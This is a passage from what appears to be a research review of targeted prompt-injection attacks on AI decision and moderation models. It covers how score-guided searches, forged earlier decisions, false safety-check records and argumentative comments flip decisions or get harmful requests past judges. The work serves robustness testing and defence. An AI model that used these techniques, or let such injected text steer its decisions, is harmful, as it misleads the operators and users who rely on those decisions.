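Wu and Lim's 510 cases are much less varied than 510 unrelated decisions would be. Of the 18 successes, the 14 that don't depend on a particular context all have the emergency-dispatch goal. The other four are all in context 16, which also includes one of the 14. No attack succeeded in the 464 cases with neither this goal nor this context.

This makes the overall success rate uncertain. After the search, the rate was 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 10.0%. Wu and Lim calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the original goals and contexts. By our calculation, about 13% of such samples would contain neither emergency dispatch nor context 16, and would therefore have no successes.

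The AUC of 1.00 for the margin among embedded cases is weaker evidence because all 13 successes had the same goal, emergency dispatch. Of the 467 failures, 464 had other goals. A predictor that used only whether the goal was emergency dispatch would score 0.997. Jev may accept this goal more easily because an emergency could justify departing from what the user asked for. If so, most of the apparent effect of margin could be an effect of the goal.

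Comparing contexts within the emergency-dispatch goal avoids this difficulty. Of the 17 such cases, nine flipped with the original text, five more flipped during the search, and three never flipped. The five that flipped during the search all had smaller margins than the three that never did. If margin were unrelated to success, this ordering would occur by chance one time in 56. This is modest evidence that margin predicts success, but it is probably the cleanest in the study because the attacker's request is the same in every case.

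The evidence on control has the opposite weakness because it seems to come from a single context. The attacker's text dominated in exactly 30 cases, the number that one context combined with 30 goals would produce, and all five successes among them belong to context 16. Zhan and colleagues describe a context that fits, in which a user asks the agent to open a recipe on a website and the tool returns only a snippet of text written entirely by the attacker. If so, comparing dominant with embedded text means comparing one web page with 16 other contexts.

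Anything else unusual about that context could explain its four new successes. In the original benchmark, Zhan and colleagues measured how strongly success was associated with the context and with the attacker's goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among direct-harm attacks, the association was 0.28 for contexts and 0.18 for goals. Agents were more easily misled when the slot could hold almost any text, such as the body of a post, than when it held something narrow, such as the name of a calendar event. The snippet slot can hold almost any text. This can't be the whole explanation, because 12 of the 17 contexts have such slots, but it shows that the attacker's share isn't the only relevant difference between contexts.

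The control fraction also adds little information beyond which context a case belongs to. Within one context, the trusted text around the slot is fixed, so the fraction varies only with the length of the attacker's request. Replacing the simple distinction between dominant and embedded text with the exact fraction raised the AUC only from 0.97 to 0.98.

### What the initial margin measures

Most of the differences in initial margin probably come from the shift that the original text had already caused. The original text raised the target's average probability by 0.043, to 0.043, so the probability without an attack must have been near zero, and Jev must have reported it as 0.00 in nearly every case. One could hardly have predicted from the reported clean probabilities that emergency dispatch was the goal most likely to succeed.

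The experiment thus shows mainly that a better attack flips the cases that already respond strongly to a simple one. An operator could use this in testing by sending each trusted test case with a fixed attack text, averaging five calls, and concentrating a more intensive search on the cases with the smallest remaining margins. In Wu and Lim's data, searching the 24 unflipped cases with the smallest margins would have found every new success with about a twentieth of the effort of searching all 501.

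But it doesn't show whether the clean margin predicts success. Wu and Lim sent every case without an attack five times in each of two experiments, so clean margins could be computed from their records, but they would be of limited use because nearly all the targets would be at 0.00. Birur and colleagues did relate success to the clean margin, on tasks where the wrong answers were more plausible.

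### How far the result extends

The low success rate of 3.5% partly reflects the attack, which rearranged one fixed request and never wrote new text to suit the case. Other attacks did much better on the same version of Jev. Birur and colleagues got their chosen answer in 36.6% of attempts, and in Hu and colleagues' tests the share of correct calls fell from 99.3% to 53.9%. Both studies used different tasks from Wu and Lim's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attack, but it suggests that the 3.5% rate shouldn't be taken as a property of Jev.

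The weak attack also limits what the study shows about the margin. In 477 of the 510 cases, the initial margin was 0.472 or more, and none of them flipped. An operator facing a more capable attacker would need to know whether a margin of 0.9 protects a decision better than one of 0.6, but this is unknown because the search wasn't strong enough to overcome either.

The study also covers only one version of one model. Wu and Lim used Jev 1.13.0 for every call, which makes the results consistent, but TypeSafe AI has since released 1.14. They didn't hold out any cases to test the patterns they found, so the AUCs describe how well margin and control fit these 510 cases. Such figures are usually lower on new cases.

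### What a confirmatory test would need

A better test would start with log-odds margins on clean inputs, calculated from unrounded logits. This requires a model with public weights, or tasks on which the attacker's target has a measurable probability before the attack. The margin should compare the target with the strongest of all the other options. Wu and Lim's version compares it only with the safe action, so an attack can make the target more likely than the safe action and still fail because Jev calls the same tool again.

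Researchers should vary control while keeping the goal, the context and the attacker's text the same. They could place one 200-character request in tool results of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 characters, which gives control fractions of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The added text should be irrelevant to the decision. If success falls as the fraction falls, the attacker's share itself affects success. If success stays the same, some other feature of context 16 was probably responsible. Repeating the test with trusted text that contradicts the attacker would show whether the amount of trusted text or its content provides the protection.

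The attack has to be strong enough to flip a good share of the decisions but not all of them, and the test should count only cases that are still unflipped when the search begins. The test also needs many goals and contexts that are vulnerable to some degree. Here, one of the 30 goals, emergency dispatch, produced most of the successes, so adding more contexts would mostly have produced more cases of that goal.

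Finally, researchers should commit to a prediction before they see the outcomes, as Wu and Lim did for their experiment on claimed relevance. They could fit a rule that combines clean margin and control fraction on half of the goals and contexts, then use it to predict which attacks succeed on the other half. Splitting the cases at random would make the test too easy, because the same goal would appear in both halves and the rule could learn which goals work. Researchers should also check that the rule predicts better than one that uses the margin alone, since control explained very little beyond the margin in Wu and Lim's data.

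## How well the margin predicts success on different models

Wu and Lim's attack was too weak to show whether a wide margin protects a decision better than a moderate one. Birur and colleagues ran a much stronger attack on seven models, and whether a wider margin helps depends on the model. Attacks on Jev succeed far more often when the clean margin is small, but on GPT-6 Luna the clean margin barely predicts whether an attack will succeed.

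### Seven models, 990 attacks each

Birur and colleagues sampled 15 records from each of 16 tasks in Decision Bench, a public collection of decisions on real data. The tasks cover seven domains, including customer support, law and software engineering, and have between two and nine possible answers. One task is to route a complaint to one of seven teams. There is one attack for each wrong answer, so the 240 records give 990 attacks. The attacker can only add text to one field and uses score feedback to choose the wording.

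All seven models had the same records, fields and targets, so the attacker's input control was similar for each, apart from the length of the added text. Differences in success come mainly from the models' margins and how far the added text can move them.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attacks on clean-correct records | Targeted success | Full control | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 99.2% | 984 | 31.6% | 20.2% | 39.6% |
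| Jev 1.13 | 98.3% | 983 | 36.6% | 21.9% | 35.0% |
| Strands Decider 2B | 90.4% | 908 | 57.3% | 39.6% | 10.8% |
| clef | 95.4% | 962 | 69.1% | 37.6% | 8.7% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 908 | 78.9% | 58.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.0% | 950 | 88.2% | 77.2% | 1.7% |
| GLiNER2.5-Decide | 65.0% | 715 | 99.4% | 98.1% | 0.0% |

Full control, as before, means making the model give every wrong answer for a record in turn. The last column shows the share of all 240 records that the model answered correctly and no attack flipped.

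Clean accuracy predicts attack success rates poorly. Luna and clef are within half a point in accuracy, but attacks on Luna succeeded 19 points more often. Strands Decider and decider-4b are equally close in accuracy, but their attack success rates differ by 22 points. Each model is scored only on the records it got right without an attack, so the two models in a pair may be scored on different attacks. This can't fully explain the gaps, because even in the worst case, scoring each pair only on the attacks they share would leave a gap of about 14 points.

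GLiNER2.5's result is harder to compare because the model answered only 156 records correctly. Those records were probably the easier ones, which should have made the model look more robust, but almost every attack succeeded.

### Success by clean margin

Birur and colleagues also sorted the attacks on each model by clean margin and split them into quarters. On Jev, success fell from 62% in the quarter with the smallest margins to 21% in the quarter with the largest. On Luna, the four rates, in the same order, were 89%, 88%, 92% and 84%.

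On Jev, the search overcame small margins in most attacks but large margins in only about a fifth. The shifts it could cause were therefore about as large as the margins, which is when the margin is most useful for predicting success. On Luna, the search overcame even the largest margins 84% of the time, so there were few failures to predict, and they were spread almost evenly across margin sizes.

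Another possible explanation is that Luna's sensitivity rises with its margin, as in the doubled linear model, so that wide-margin decisions are no harder to flip even for a weak attacker. A weaker attack could distinguish the two explanations. Birur and colleagues also tried nine fixed texts on every record, and on Luna these succeeded in 20.9% of attempts on average. If their success rate falls as the margin widens, the main search was strong enough to hide the pattern. If the rate stays flat, Luna's reported margins are of little use for predicting how easily its decisions flip.

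For Jev, the paper reports success rates for only the first and last quarters of cases and puts the middle two in a supplement. The overall success rates imply that the middle quarters averaged about 32% if the figures are for Jev 1.13, or 22% if they are for 1.14. In either case, most of the fall in success is between the closest quarter of cases and the rest.

A second comparison in the paper covers more models and divides the attacks into two groups. In the first group, the target started with a probability below 0.01 while another answer had at least 0.99, a margin of at least 4.6 in log-odds. The second group contains all other attacks.

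| Model | Success on these wide-margin attacks | Success on all other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 26% | 62% |
| Strands Decider 2B | 11% | 60% |
| clef | 47% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 88% | 89% |

So the margin helps on three of the four models. The overall rates imply that about 70% of the attacks on Jev 1.13 were in the wide-margin group, but only about 5% of those on Strands Decider and clef. Jev rounds to two decimals, so most attacks on it started from almost identical reported margins. Any ranking within that group depends largely on rounding.

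Birur and colleagues use this comparison to study the search. When the target's probability is below 0.01, their program can't use it to tell whether an edit helped. A wide margin may therefore protect Jev partly because this search can't detect progress, and the margin might be less of an obstacle to an attacker using a different method.

The margin also predicted success in *One Word Opens the Gate* (2026), which tested attacks through option names on LAYA-TD, a decision model that screens requests to an AI agent. On jailbreak screening, the share of decisions that the attacks reversed fell from 55% to 0% as the clean margin grew. Over three tasks, LAYA-TD's median probability for a correct block was only 0.57, and the highest was 0.82. In log-odds, these are margins of 0.3 and 1.5, so even a modest shift can reverse the close decisions and leave the rest unchanged.

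### Tasks

Success varies as much between tasks as between models. Attacks on Jev succeeded only 3% to 9% of the time when the task was to route a complaint, identify its subject, or label a contract clause. When the task was to identify which file a software fix changed, attacks on every model succeeded at least 83% of the time.

Birur and colleagues suggest that this depends on whether the attacker's text contradicts the evidence. The same explanation fit Wang and colleagues' results on MuSR and BoolQ. A bug report may not identify the faulty file, so an attacker who names a plausible one adds to the evidence without contradicting it. This explanation fits the results, but Birur and colleagues proposed it after seeing them.

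The three tasks on which Jev did well make up more than a quarter of the 990 attacks. Without them, the attack success rate on Jev 1.13 would be about 48% instead of 36.6%. An operator should therefore look for results on a similar task before relying on an average.

Differences between tasks could also explain part of the margin result. If Jev's margins are small on the bug reports and large on the complaints, sorting attacks by margin would mostly sort them by task. Success would then fall as the margin widened even if the margin had no effect within any task. The paper's main results don't break down the margin quarters by task, so it isn't clear how much of the fall from 62% to 21% would remain if attacks were compared within the same task.

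### Menu size and full control

An attacker has full control of a record when it can force every wrong answer, which means overcoming the margin to the least likely answer as well as the margin to the runner-up. Full control should therefore be rarer on menus with more answers. The table shows how often the attacker achieved it.

| Model | 1 wrong answer | 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
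| Jev 1.14 | 27% | 48% | 29% | 2% |
| Jev 1.13 | 31% | 55% | 31% | 1% |
| Strands Decider 2B | 76% | 87% | 38% | 13% |
| clef | 80% | 48% | 28% | 26% |
| decider-4b | 53% | 86% | 57% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 86% | 85% | 64% |
| GLiNER2.5-Decide | 100% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

On most models, full control is rarest on the longest menus, but it doesn't fall steadily as menus get longer. Only two tasks have a single wrong answer, so the first column mostly reflects how hard those tasks are. Of the 105 records with five or more wrong answers, 45 come from the three tasks on which Jev did well, so Jev's 1% and 2% may reflect those tasks as much as the length of the menu. On Luna, by contrast, the attacker could choose any wrong answer on most records with long menus.

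### Versions and interfaces

Jev 1.14 is slightly more robust than 1.13, but some attacks succeed only on the newer version. Both versions were correct before the attack in 981 cases. The attacker succeeded on both versions in 251 of these, on neither in 566, only on 1.13 in 107 and only on 1.14 in 57.

Some of these changes may be noise. The search generates new text each time, so two runs on the same version would probably also succeed on slightly different cases. The 57 new failures were concentrated in a task that assigns companies to industries, and all 15 records in that task had incomplete evidence because the dataset truncates long fields. The new failures may therefore be weak evidence about tasks with complete records.

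Attack success also depends on how an operator calls the model. Birur and colleagues attacked Luna through OpenAI's ordinary chat interface as well as the Decisions API. Through chat, targeted success fell from 88.2% to 76.5% and full control from 77.2% to 45.2%. When Luna reasoned at length before answering, the rates fell further, to 59.9% and 33.1%. The two interfaces differ in several ways, including the instructions Luna receives and the precision of the probabilities, so it isn't clear which difference affected the rates. But a margin measured through one interface shouldn't be used to predict the success of attacks through the other.

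### Comparisons with fixed attack texts

A search adapts to each model, which makes it hard to tell whether one model is more sensitive or just easier to search. *DecisionRobust* avoids this problem by sending the same texts to 30 model configurations. One of its sets contains 374 injections, most of which tell the model which answer to give. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average probability of the right answer before | After |
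|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 98.1% | 8.3% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| OpenJEV | 97.1% | 13.4% | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Liquid D1 | 96.0% | 52.4% | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| KEV | 88.8% | 59.1% | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| OpenAI's Decisions API | 85.3% | 57.2% | 0.77 | 0.52 |

Before the attack, OpenJEV and Liquid D1 were about equally accurate and gave the right answer the same average probability. The same attack texts lowered that probability more than twice as much on OpenJEV as on Liquid D1. An operator comparing only the results from before the attack would have had no reason to prefer Liquid D1.

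The same holds across the 30 configurations, where the rank correlation between the average clean probability of the right answer and accuracy under attack is about −0.2. Models that were more confident on clean inputs were, if anything, slightly less accurate under attack. The average probability only roughly approximates the margin, but the result supports using margins to rank cases within a model rather than to rank models.

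The table also reverses the order from *JevBreak*, where Luna was much more vulnerable than Jev. One reason is that the researchers chose texts that fooled more of six models, including Jev but not OpenAI's, so Jev's result looks worse than it would on unselected texts. The kind of text also matters. In Birur and colleagues' tests, a bare command worked on Luna only 1.2% of the time, but adding a false record of an earlier decision raised the success rate to 68.2%. A test made up mostly of bare commands would therefore make Luna look safe.

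*DecisionRobust* found a similar reversal for GLiNER2.5. In a test with small edits to the text, its failure rate of 11.4% was the lowest of the 24 models not used to choose the attacks. In the injection test, 55.3% of attacks on it produced the attacker's answer.

### Decision models, chat models and safety classifiers

In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Jev with five chat models from the GPT and GLM families, used as judges, and with small safety classifiers. One of their tests comes close to measuring the attainable shift directly. Each judge rated a request's potential harm from 0 to 3, and a rating of at least 2 could get the request blocked instead of sent for review. The attacker added a sentence asking only for the reasons behind the harmful act.

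The attack text lowered the average rating on Jev by 0.31, from 2.53 to 2.23 after rounding, and none of the requests that Jev had blocked got through. On the chat models, it lowered the average rating by 1.20 to 1.41, and 32% to 57% of the blocked requests got through. Jev and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had each caught 79% of the harmful requests without an attack, but the same text evidently caused a much larger shift on Astra.

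This may overstate the chat models' weakness. A request for reasons is less harmful than a request for instructions, so letting it through isn't necessarily a mistake. Jev's advantage is also narrow, since 9% of the requests got past Jev when the sentence also gave a teaching purpose.

Jev did worse on phishing emails. When the attacker added false results from earlier safety checks, up to 29% of the emails that Jev had flagged got through. The rate was 33% on Astra and 8% to 11% on the GLM models. Similar forgeries had never worked on Jev in the moderation test. When one sentence called the email a training example, Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 62% of the phishing it had previously caught, but the same sentence had no effect on Jev. The ranking of the models depends on both the task and the attack.

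Li and colleagues also tried to test whether the margin predicts success by comparing requests near Jev's blocking threshold with requests far from it. Only 5 of the 79 requests that Jev blocked were within 0.2 of the threshold, so they took the "near" group from another dataset of short, blunt requests. On average, these were farther from the threshold than the "far" group, with a margin of 0.87 compared with 0.71. Adding long harmless text changed almost no decisions in either group, but both groups were far from the threshold on average, so the result is weak evidence about close decisions. Researchers should measure each case's margin before grouping cases by it.

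### A quantum classifier

The margin separates two models more clearly in a study of quantum classifiers. Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026), in *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, trained small quantum circuits to tell malicious network traffic from normal traffic. Each circuit returns a number between −1 and 1. Its sign gives the answer, and its distance from zero is the margin.

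One model had a median margin of 0.54 and an accuracy of 92.2%. The other had a median margin of 0.07 and an accuracy of 86.8%. The attacker knew the gradients and could change each input by up to a fixed amount.

| Budget, as a share of the input's range | Success, narrow-margin model | Success, wide-margin model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| 3.2% | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| 6.4% | 60.0% | 5.0% |
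| 15.9% | 91.1% | 71.7% |

Ajmal and colleagues describe this as roughly a tenfold difference in the budget needed. In a smaller test, the wide-margin model lost 30% of its detections at a budget of 9.5%. It would therefore reach the narrow-margin model's 48.9% loss at a budget between 9.5% and 15.9%, or six to ten times what the narrow-margin model required.

The study doesn't show that the margin caused the difference, because the two models also had different training methods, and Ajmal and colleagues say they couldn't separate the two factors. They tried to vary the margin by stopping a single training method at different points, but the margins stayed between 0.22 and 0.75, and their relation to attack success was inconsistent.

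A further experiment shows why raw margins can mislead. Simulated hardware noise left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the median margin from 0.54 to 0.06. Attack success at a fixed budget rose only from 33.3% to 53.3%, partly because this kind of noise pulls every output toward zero, which shrinks the attacker's shift along with the margin, whereas doubling the linear model increased both.

### When the hardest decisions are worth the most

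So far, each decision has counted equally, but when an agent acts repeatedly, as a program playing a video game does, an attacker can choose which decisions to attack. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) timed their attacks for moments when the agent had a large preference gap, meaning a large difference in preference between its most and least preferred actions. A mistake could lose the game when the agent strongly prefers one action, whereas when it is nearly indifferent, its actions probably lead to similar results, so changing one would have little effect.

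Attackers would therefore avoid many of the decisions that are easiest to flip. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions and the attacker can interfere with five. Ninety have a margin of 0.5 in log-odds, and the agent loses 1 point for each one it gets wrong. The other ten have a margin of 4, and the agent loses 20 points for each error. An attacker who can shift the log-odds by 1.5 can flip only decisions in the first group, so the agent loses 5 points. An attacker who can shift them by 6 would flip five decisions in the second group, and the agent would lose 100 points.

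The preference gap is the difference in probability between an agent's most and least likely actions, so it can be large even when the margin between the top two is zero. If an agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the preference gap is 0.47 but the margin is zero. A tiny change would swap the first two actions, perhaps harmlessly, while forcing the third would require a shift of 3.2 in log-odds.

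The same applies to single decisions. A complaint that fits two teams almost equally well has a small margin, and sending it to the second team may do little harm. Dismissing a leaked password that is obviously real could do serious harm, even though that decision may have a large margin. On a model like Luna, where large margins offered little protection, an operator who reviewed only close decisions could miss the most harmful attacks. Operators should estimate the harm an error would do separately from the margin.

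### A protocol for comparing models

1. **Use the same cases.** Send each model the same records, menus and targets. Report success on the clean-correct cases that all the models share as well as on each model's own, because a weak model can shrink the shared set considerably.

2. **Group by margin within each model.** Measure the clean margin toward the attacker's target in log-odds, then divide each model's cases into quarters. A shared cut-off would produce very uneven groups. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, found median logit gaps of 5.5 for one image classifier and 14.4 for another. A cut-off of 5 would put nearly half of the first model's cases in the low group but probably little more than a tenth of the second's. Keep cases with the same rounded margin together, even if this makes the groups unequal.

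3. **Give every attack the same budget.** Allow the same edits, text length and number of queries, and report success after 1, 10, 50 and 250 queries. If success is flat across margins at 250 queries, the results at 10 may show whether the attack was too strong for margins to matter. Repeat the whole search on at least one model to see how much the results change by chance.

4. **Measure ordinary instability.** Li and colleagues sent unchanged moderation requests again and found that Jev's decision changed 1.0% of the time, compared with 4.8% to 8.6% for the chat models. A 5% attack success rate would be strong evidence of an effect on Jev but could be noise on a chat model.

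5. **Calculate clustered intervals.** Attacks on the same record tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated attacks. Birur and colleagues use Wilson intervals, which treat attacks as independent. For Luna, this gives 88.2% plus or minus about 2 points. If all the attacks on a record had the same outcome, the 950 attacks would be worth only about 228, and the interval would be twice as wide. Resampling whole tasks, and then whole records within them, takes this into account.

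6. **Predict new cases.** Fit the relation between margin and success on some tasks, then forecast success on the others. Compare the forecast with one that uses only the model's overall success rate, since a margin that can't improve on that is of little use. The shift must also come from other cases. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that an answer can flip only if the clean margin is no larger than a bound based on the change in the logits. Measuring that change on the same attacked input and then checking the rule proves nothing, because the rule can't fail.

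## How attackers search for inputs that close the margin

An attacker rarely causes the largest possible shift at the first attempt. Hu and colleagues compared a single proposed edit with a full search on 465 of their attacks on Jev. The single edit flipped 13.1% of correct decisions, and the search flipped 43.2%. How close an attacker gets to the largest possible shift therefore depends on how well they can search, which may be easier when the decision model returns a probability for every answer.

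### From one attempt to a search

The main attacks on decision models share a simple loop. A language model proposes some text, a program adds it to the input and reads the returned probabilities, and later proposals build on the texts that helped most. To judge what helped, the program can compute

score = ln( p(target) / p(strongest other answer) )

This is the margin in log-odds from the attacker's side. It is negative while another answer is more likely than the target and positive once the target is the most likely answer. The formula uses the most likely other answer because the target has to beat all the others.

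Suppose a customer wants their complaint to reach the mortgage team, whose logit is 3.0 below debt collection's, and the form has room for three more sentences. The customer uses a language model to write candidate sentences. One in 20 raises the mortgage logit by 1.2 and the rest have no effect, so the attack needs three useful sentences. If the customer sees only the chosen team, they notice no change until all three are in place, and a random set of three works once in 8,000 attempts. Seeing the probabilities lets them find the useful sentences one at a time, because the first raises the mortgage team's probability from 0.03 to 0.10. They keep that sentence and look for the next, and finding all three takes about 60 attempts.

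If one sentence were enough to flip the decision, a customer who could see the model's probabilities would need about 20 attempts, the same as a customer who could see only the decision. Score feedback is therefore more useful the more often an attack has to be built up in steps.

### Three searches with different rules

In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) insert background details that seem to belong in the input. In one case, Jev assigned a probability of 0.97 to the right answer to a question about climate ethics. After they added one sentence about a related issue, Jev assigned 0.54 to the wrong answer they were targeting. That answer had initially trailed the right one by at least 3.5 in log-odds, so a single sentence can close a large margin.

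Birur and colleagues append text that may openly state the answer the attacker wants. LEVER, the attack by Wang and colleagues, appends comments that may argue for a wrong answer but may not add any fact about the case. The table compares the three searches on Jev 1.13.

| | Xu and colleagues | Birur and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted text | up to 4 inserted sentences, new facts allowed | text appended to one field, may state the answer | up to 10 appended comments, no new facts |
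| Target | most likely wrong answer | every wrong answer in turn | any wrong answer |
| Query limit | 64 | 256 | 100 |
| Lead required for success | any | 0.2 in log-odds | usually 0.1 in probability |
| Success on Jev 1.13 | 61.4% | 36.6% | 34.7% |

These percentages don't show which attack is strongest, because they depend on how success is counted and which tasks are tested. Birur and colleagues' rate on Jev 1.13 would be about 64% instead of 36.6% if they counted a record as broken when they could force at least one wrong answer. That attacker would also have more queries, since each wrong answer gets its own search. Wang and colleagues' rate would be 44.9% if any flip counted. Xu and colleagues' success on Jev ranged from 40.0% on legal reasoning to 85.7% on choosing an AI agent's next tool.

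The query limits also differ in what they include. The language model that writes Xu and colleagues' additions also checks them in a separate call, and rejects any that don't fit the input or that change the right answer. Rejected additions don't count towards the limit of 64. Most successes come early, as they did in Wu and Lim's 24-round search. Xu and colleagues had flipped 40.4% of Jev's correct decisions after 16 evaluations, about two thirds of their final total.

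The margin still predicts success in these searches. Xu and colleagues grouped decisions from four systems by the probability each system had assigned to the right answer before the attack. The systems were Jev; OpenSourceJev, an open imitation of Jev; Von, a small open decision model; and Qwen, a language model restricted to choosing a numbered option.

| Probability of the right answer | Jev | OpenSourceJev | Von | Qwen |
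|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.7 | 88% | 86% | 89% | 93% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 78% | 79% | 72% | 85% |
| 0.9 or more | 46% | 67% | 60% | 59% |

The attack succeeds less often on all four systems as the model becomes more confident, but its success rate stays high even in the last row. The groups mix different tasks, and the task evidently makes a large difference even among decisions with a probability of at least 0.9. In that group, the attack flipped 6 of Jev's 46 decisions on legal reasoning and 41 of its 51 decisions on choosing a tool.

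### How much the scores help

Birur and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker depends heavily on the scores. In their wide-margin attacks, the target's probability started too low to guide the search. These attacks succeeded 26% of the time on Jev 1.13, compared with 62% for the other attacks. A wide margin barely changed the success rate on GPT-6 Luna, and they explain that many attacks on Luna succeed in the opening round, before the program needs the scores.

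The flip condition predicts a lower success rate at wide margins, regardless of how precisely a model reports its probabilities. The results on Strands Decider suggest that the margin matters more than this precision. Strands Decider reports four decimals, so the program could see much smaller changes there than on Jev. Yet success on Strands Decider fell the most, from 60% to 11%, although only about 50 attacks were in the wide-margin group. While the target answer's probability is below 0.01, the program falls back on other signs of progress, such as a fall in the leading answer's probability.

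Xu and colleagues compared searches with and without scores on 140 decisions that Jev had got right. Birur and colleagues did not run a search without scores. Both of Xu and colleagues' searches built on earlier texts and were limited to 64 evaluations. The search with scores prioritized texts that had brought the target closer to winning. The search without scores received only whether the answer had changed, so it chose among earlier texts at random until the first flip. The search with scores succeeded on 63.6% of decisions and the search without them on 56.4%, a difference of 7.1 points (95% interval 2.1 to 12.9).

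Both versions used the probabilities to decide when to stop, but this can't have affected the comparison, because they stopped only after an attack had succeeded. A more serious limitation is that both aimed at the wrong answer with the highest probability before the attack, and someone who sees only answers wouldn't know which one that was. The test may therefore understate how much seeing the scores helps an attacker, particularly one who doesn't care which wrong answer results.

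Xu and colleagues also tried starting each attempt from the original input instead of building on earlier texts. This flipped 48.0% of 508 decisions, compared with 61.4% for the full search, and the two methods did about equally well over the first 16 evaluations. Adding a single sentence was enough to flip 41.5% of the decisions. Many attacks are therefore closer to the case where the customer needs one good sentence than to the case where they need three, which probably explains why the scores add so little.

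Decisions also differ widely in how easily they can be flipped. Almost any reasonable attempt evidently works on some, while dozens fail on others. A single attempt succeeded 16.9% of the time. If every decision had that chance of flipping on each attempt, 16 separate attempts would flip 95% of them, but 64 flipped fewer than half.

### One model behind two interfaces

Birur and colleagues compared targeted attacks on Luna through its Decisions API and its chat interface. The chat interface returned no probabilities for the options, so the researchers sent each text nine times and counted how often Luna gave each answer. Targeted success was 88.2% through the Decisions API and 76.5% through chat with reasoning turned off.

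These estimates are crude. They move in steps of 1/9, and an answer with a true probability of 0.05 would be missing from all nine replies 63% of the time. Each evaluation also needs nine calls, and a successful attack cost about seven times as much as one through the Decisions API, counting only input tokens for chat. The attacker still got the chosen answer in more than three quarters of attempts.

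Several other things changed with the interface, so the 11.7-point gap doesn't show how much the scores alone help an attacker. The chat version received the descriptions of the options but not their names, although the attack texts used the names. It had no system prompt, whereas the Decisions API may add hidden instructions that present the record as authoritative. OpenAI may also have trained the model behind the Decisions API to give calibrated probabilities, which could make it respond more to confident claims. The researchers took the majority of nine varied replies in chat but a single, nearly repeatable answer from the Decisions API. The weights may also differ, because the only evidence that they are the same is that both interfaces report the same model name.

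A text that works through one interface often fails through the other. When Birur and colleagues sent the texts they had developed on the Decisions API to the chat version, only 28.0% produced the chosen answer. Of the attacks on correct decisions that the searches on both interfaces tried, 178 succeeded only through the Decisions API and 70 only through chat. An attacker who develops texts on one interface and uses them on the other would therefore lose much of the benefit of the search.

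### What rounding or hiding scores could achieve

A vendor could try to slow these searches by reporting less precise probabilities. Jev and the Decisions API already round to two decimals, and attackers still succeed. Birur and colleagues give the example of a leading answer that falls from 0.93 to 0.71 while the target stays at 0.00. The attacker can tell from this drop that the text is working, and rounding to one decimal would still show a fall from 0.9 to 0.7. In the router, the same rounding would show the first useful sentence raising the mortgage team's probability from 0.0 to 0.1. None of the three studies tested coarser rounding, but it would have to be very coarse to hide changes this large.

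Hiding the scores completely would force attackers to search using only the model's answers, which reduced their success rate from 63.6% to 56.4% in Xu and colleagues' test. If the answers vary between calls, as Luna's do in chat, an attacker can recover rough probabilities by repeating each request.

An attacker who gets no replies from the target model can search for texts on a different model and then use them on the target. Xu and colleagues sent Jev the texts they had written for the other three systems, counting only decisions that Jev had got right. Between 24% and 25% of the texts moved Jev to the chosen wrong answer without further search, even though the test included texts that had failed on the system they were written for. Texts that Hu and colleagues had developed on Jev also worked on other models, flipping 34.0% to 51.7% of the correct decisions of eight open models.

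Attackers can also practise in advance. Xu and colleagues trained their text-writing model on successful additions to one set of questions, then tested it on new questions. Its single-attempt success rate on Jev rose from 16.1% to 21.9%. The attacker still needs a model to practise on, but doesn't need the scores for the case they want to change.

Removing access altogether would therefore help more than hiding the probability scores, but a vendor that sells a hosted model to the public can hardly do that. Operators also need the scores to set confidence thresholds and measure margins, and hiding them seems to reduce attack success only modestly.

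### What kind of text moves a decision

In Birur and colleagues' tests, a bare command rarely worked on Luna and succeeded at most 2.1% of the time on either version of Jev. Adding a false record that someone had already decided the case raised the success rate by 16.7 percentage points on Jev 1.13 and by more on Luna. On Luna and both versions of Jev, about half of the successful texts that their search found contained no instruction.

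Birur and colleagues suggest that decision models respond to such claims because real records contain reviews and earlier decisions, which ought to influence the answer. A model can learn to ignore instructions in a customer's complaint, but it can't check whether a reviewer approved the case. Encoding the text to disguise it weakened the attack on nearly every model, which also suggests that the models respond to its meaning.

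The pattern doesn't hold for every model. A single bare instruction usually succeeded against GLiNER2.5. Hu and colleagues' searched commands also flipped 92.0% of Jev's correct decisions, far more than Birur and colleagues' fixed command. But the two tests used different kinds of command. Hu and colleagues' program could try many wordings and include false claims, such as invented changes to the criteria. A single attempt at this kind of attack worked only about a quarter of the time.

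Reasoning before answering seems to protect against commands more than against false claims. When Luna reasoned in chat, the share of successful texts that contained an instruction fell from 32% to 17%. But the success rate of a fixed text containing a forged result from an earlier classification rose from 36.1% to 44.8%.

Wang and colleagues' comments use only argument, without commands or claims of authority. Each one reinterprets a fact in the record, adds a step of reasoning, proposes another reading of the question's criterion, or presents a wrong answer as better supported. The researchers removed parts of the attack in turn and tested each version on the same 59 decisions by Jev.

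| Version of the attack | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|
| full attack, three runs | 21, 24 and 22 |
| writing model gets no feedback on earlier comments | 19 |
| way of arguing chosen at random | 21 |
| no particular way of arguing requested | 5 |
| no check for new facts | 30 |

The attack depends mainly on the instructions about how to argue. Without them, the writing model kept adding facts, and the check rejected every opening comment on 31 of the 59 cases. Feedback to the writing model made little difference, although the search still used Jev's probabilities to choose which comments to build on.

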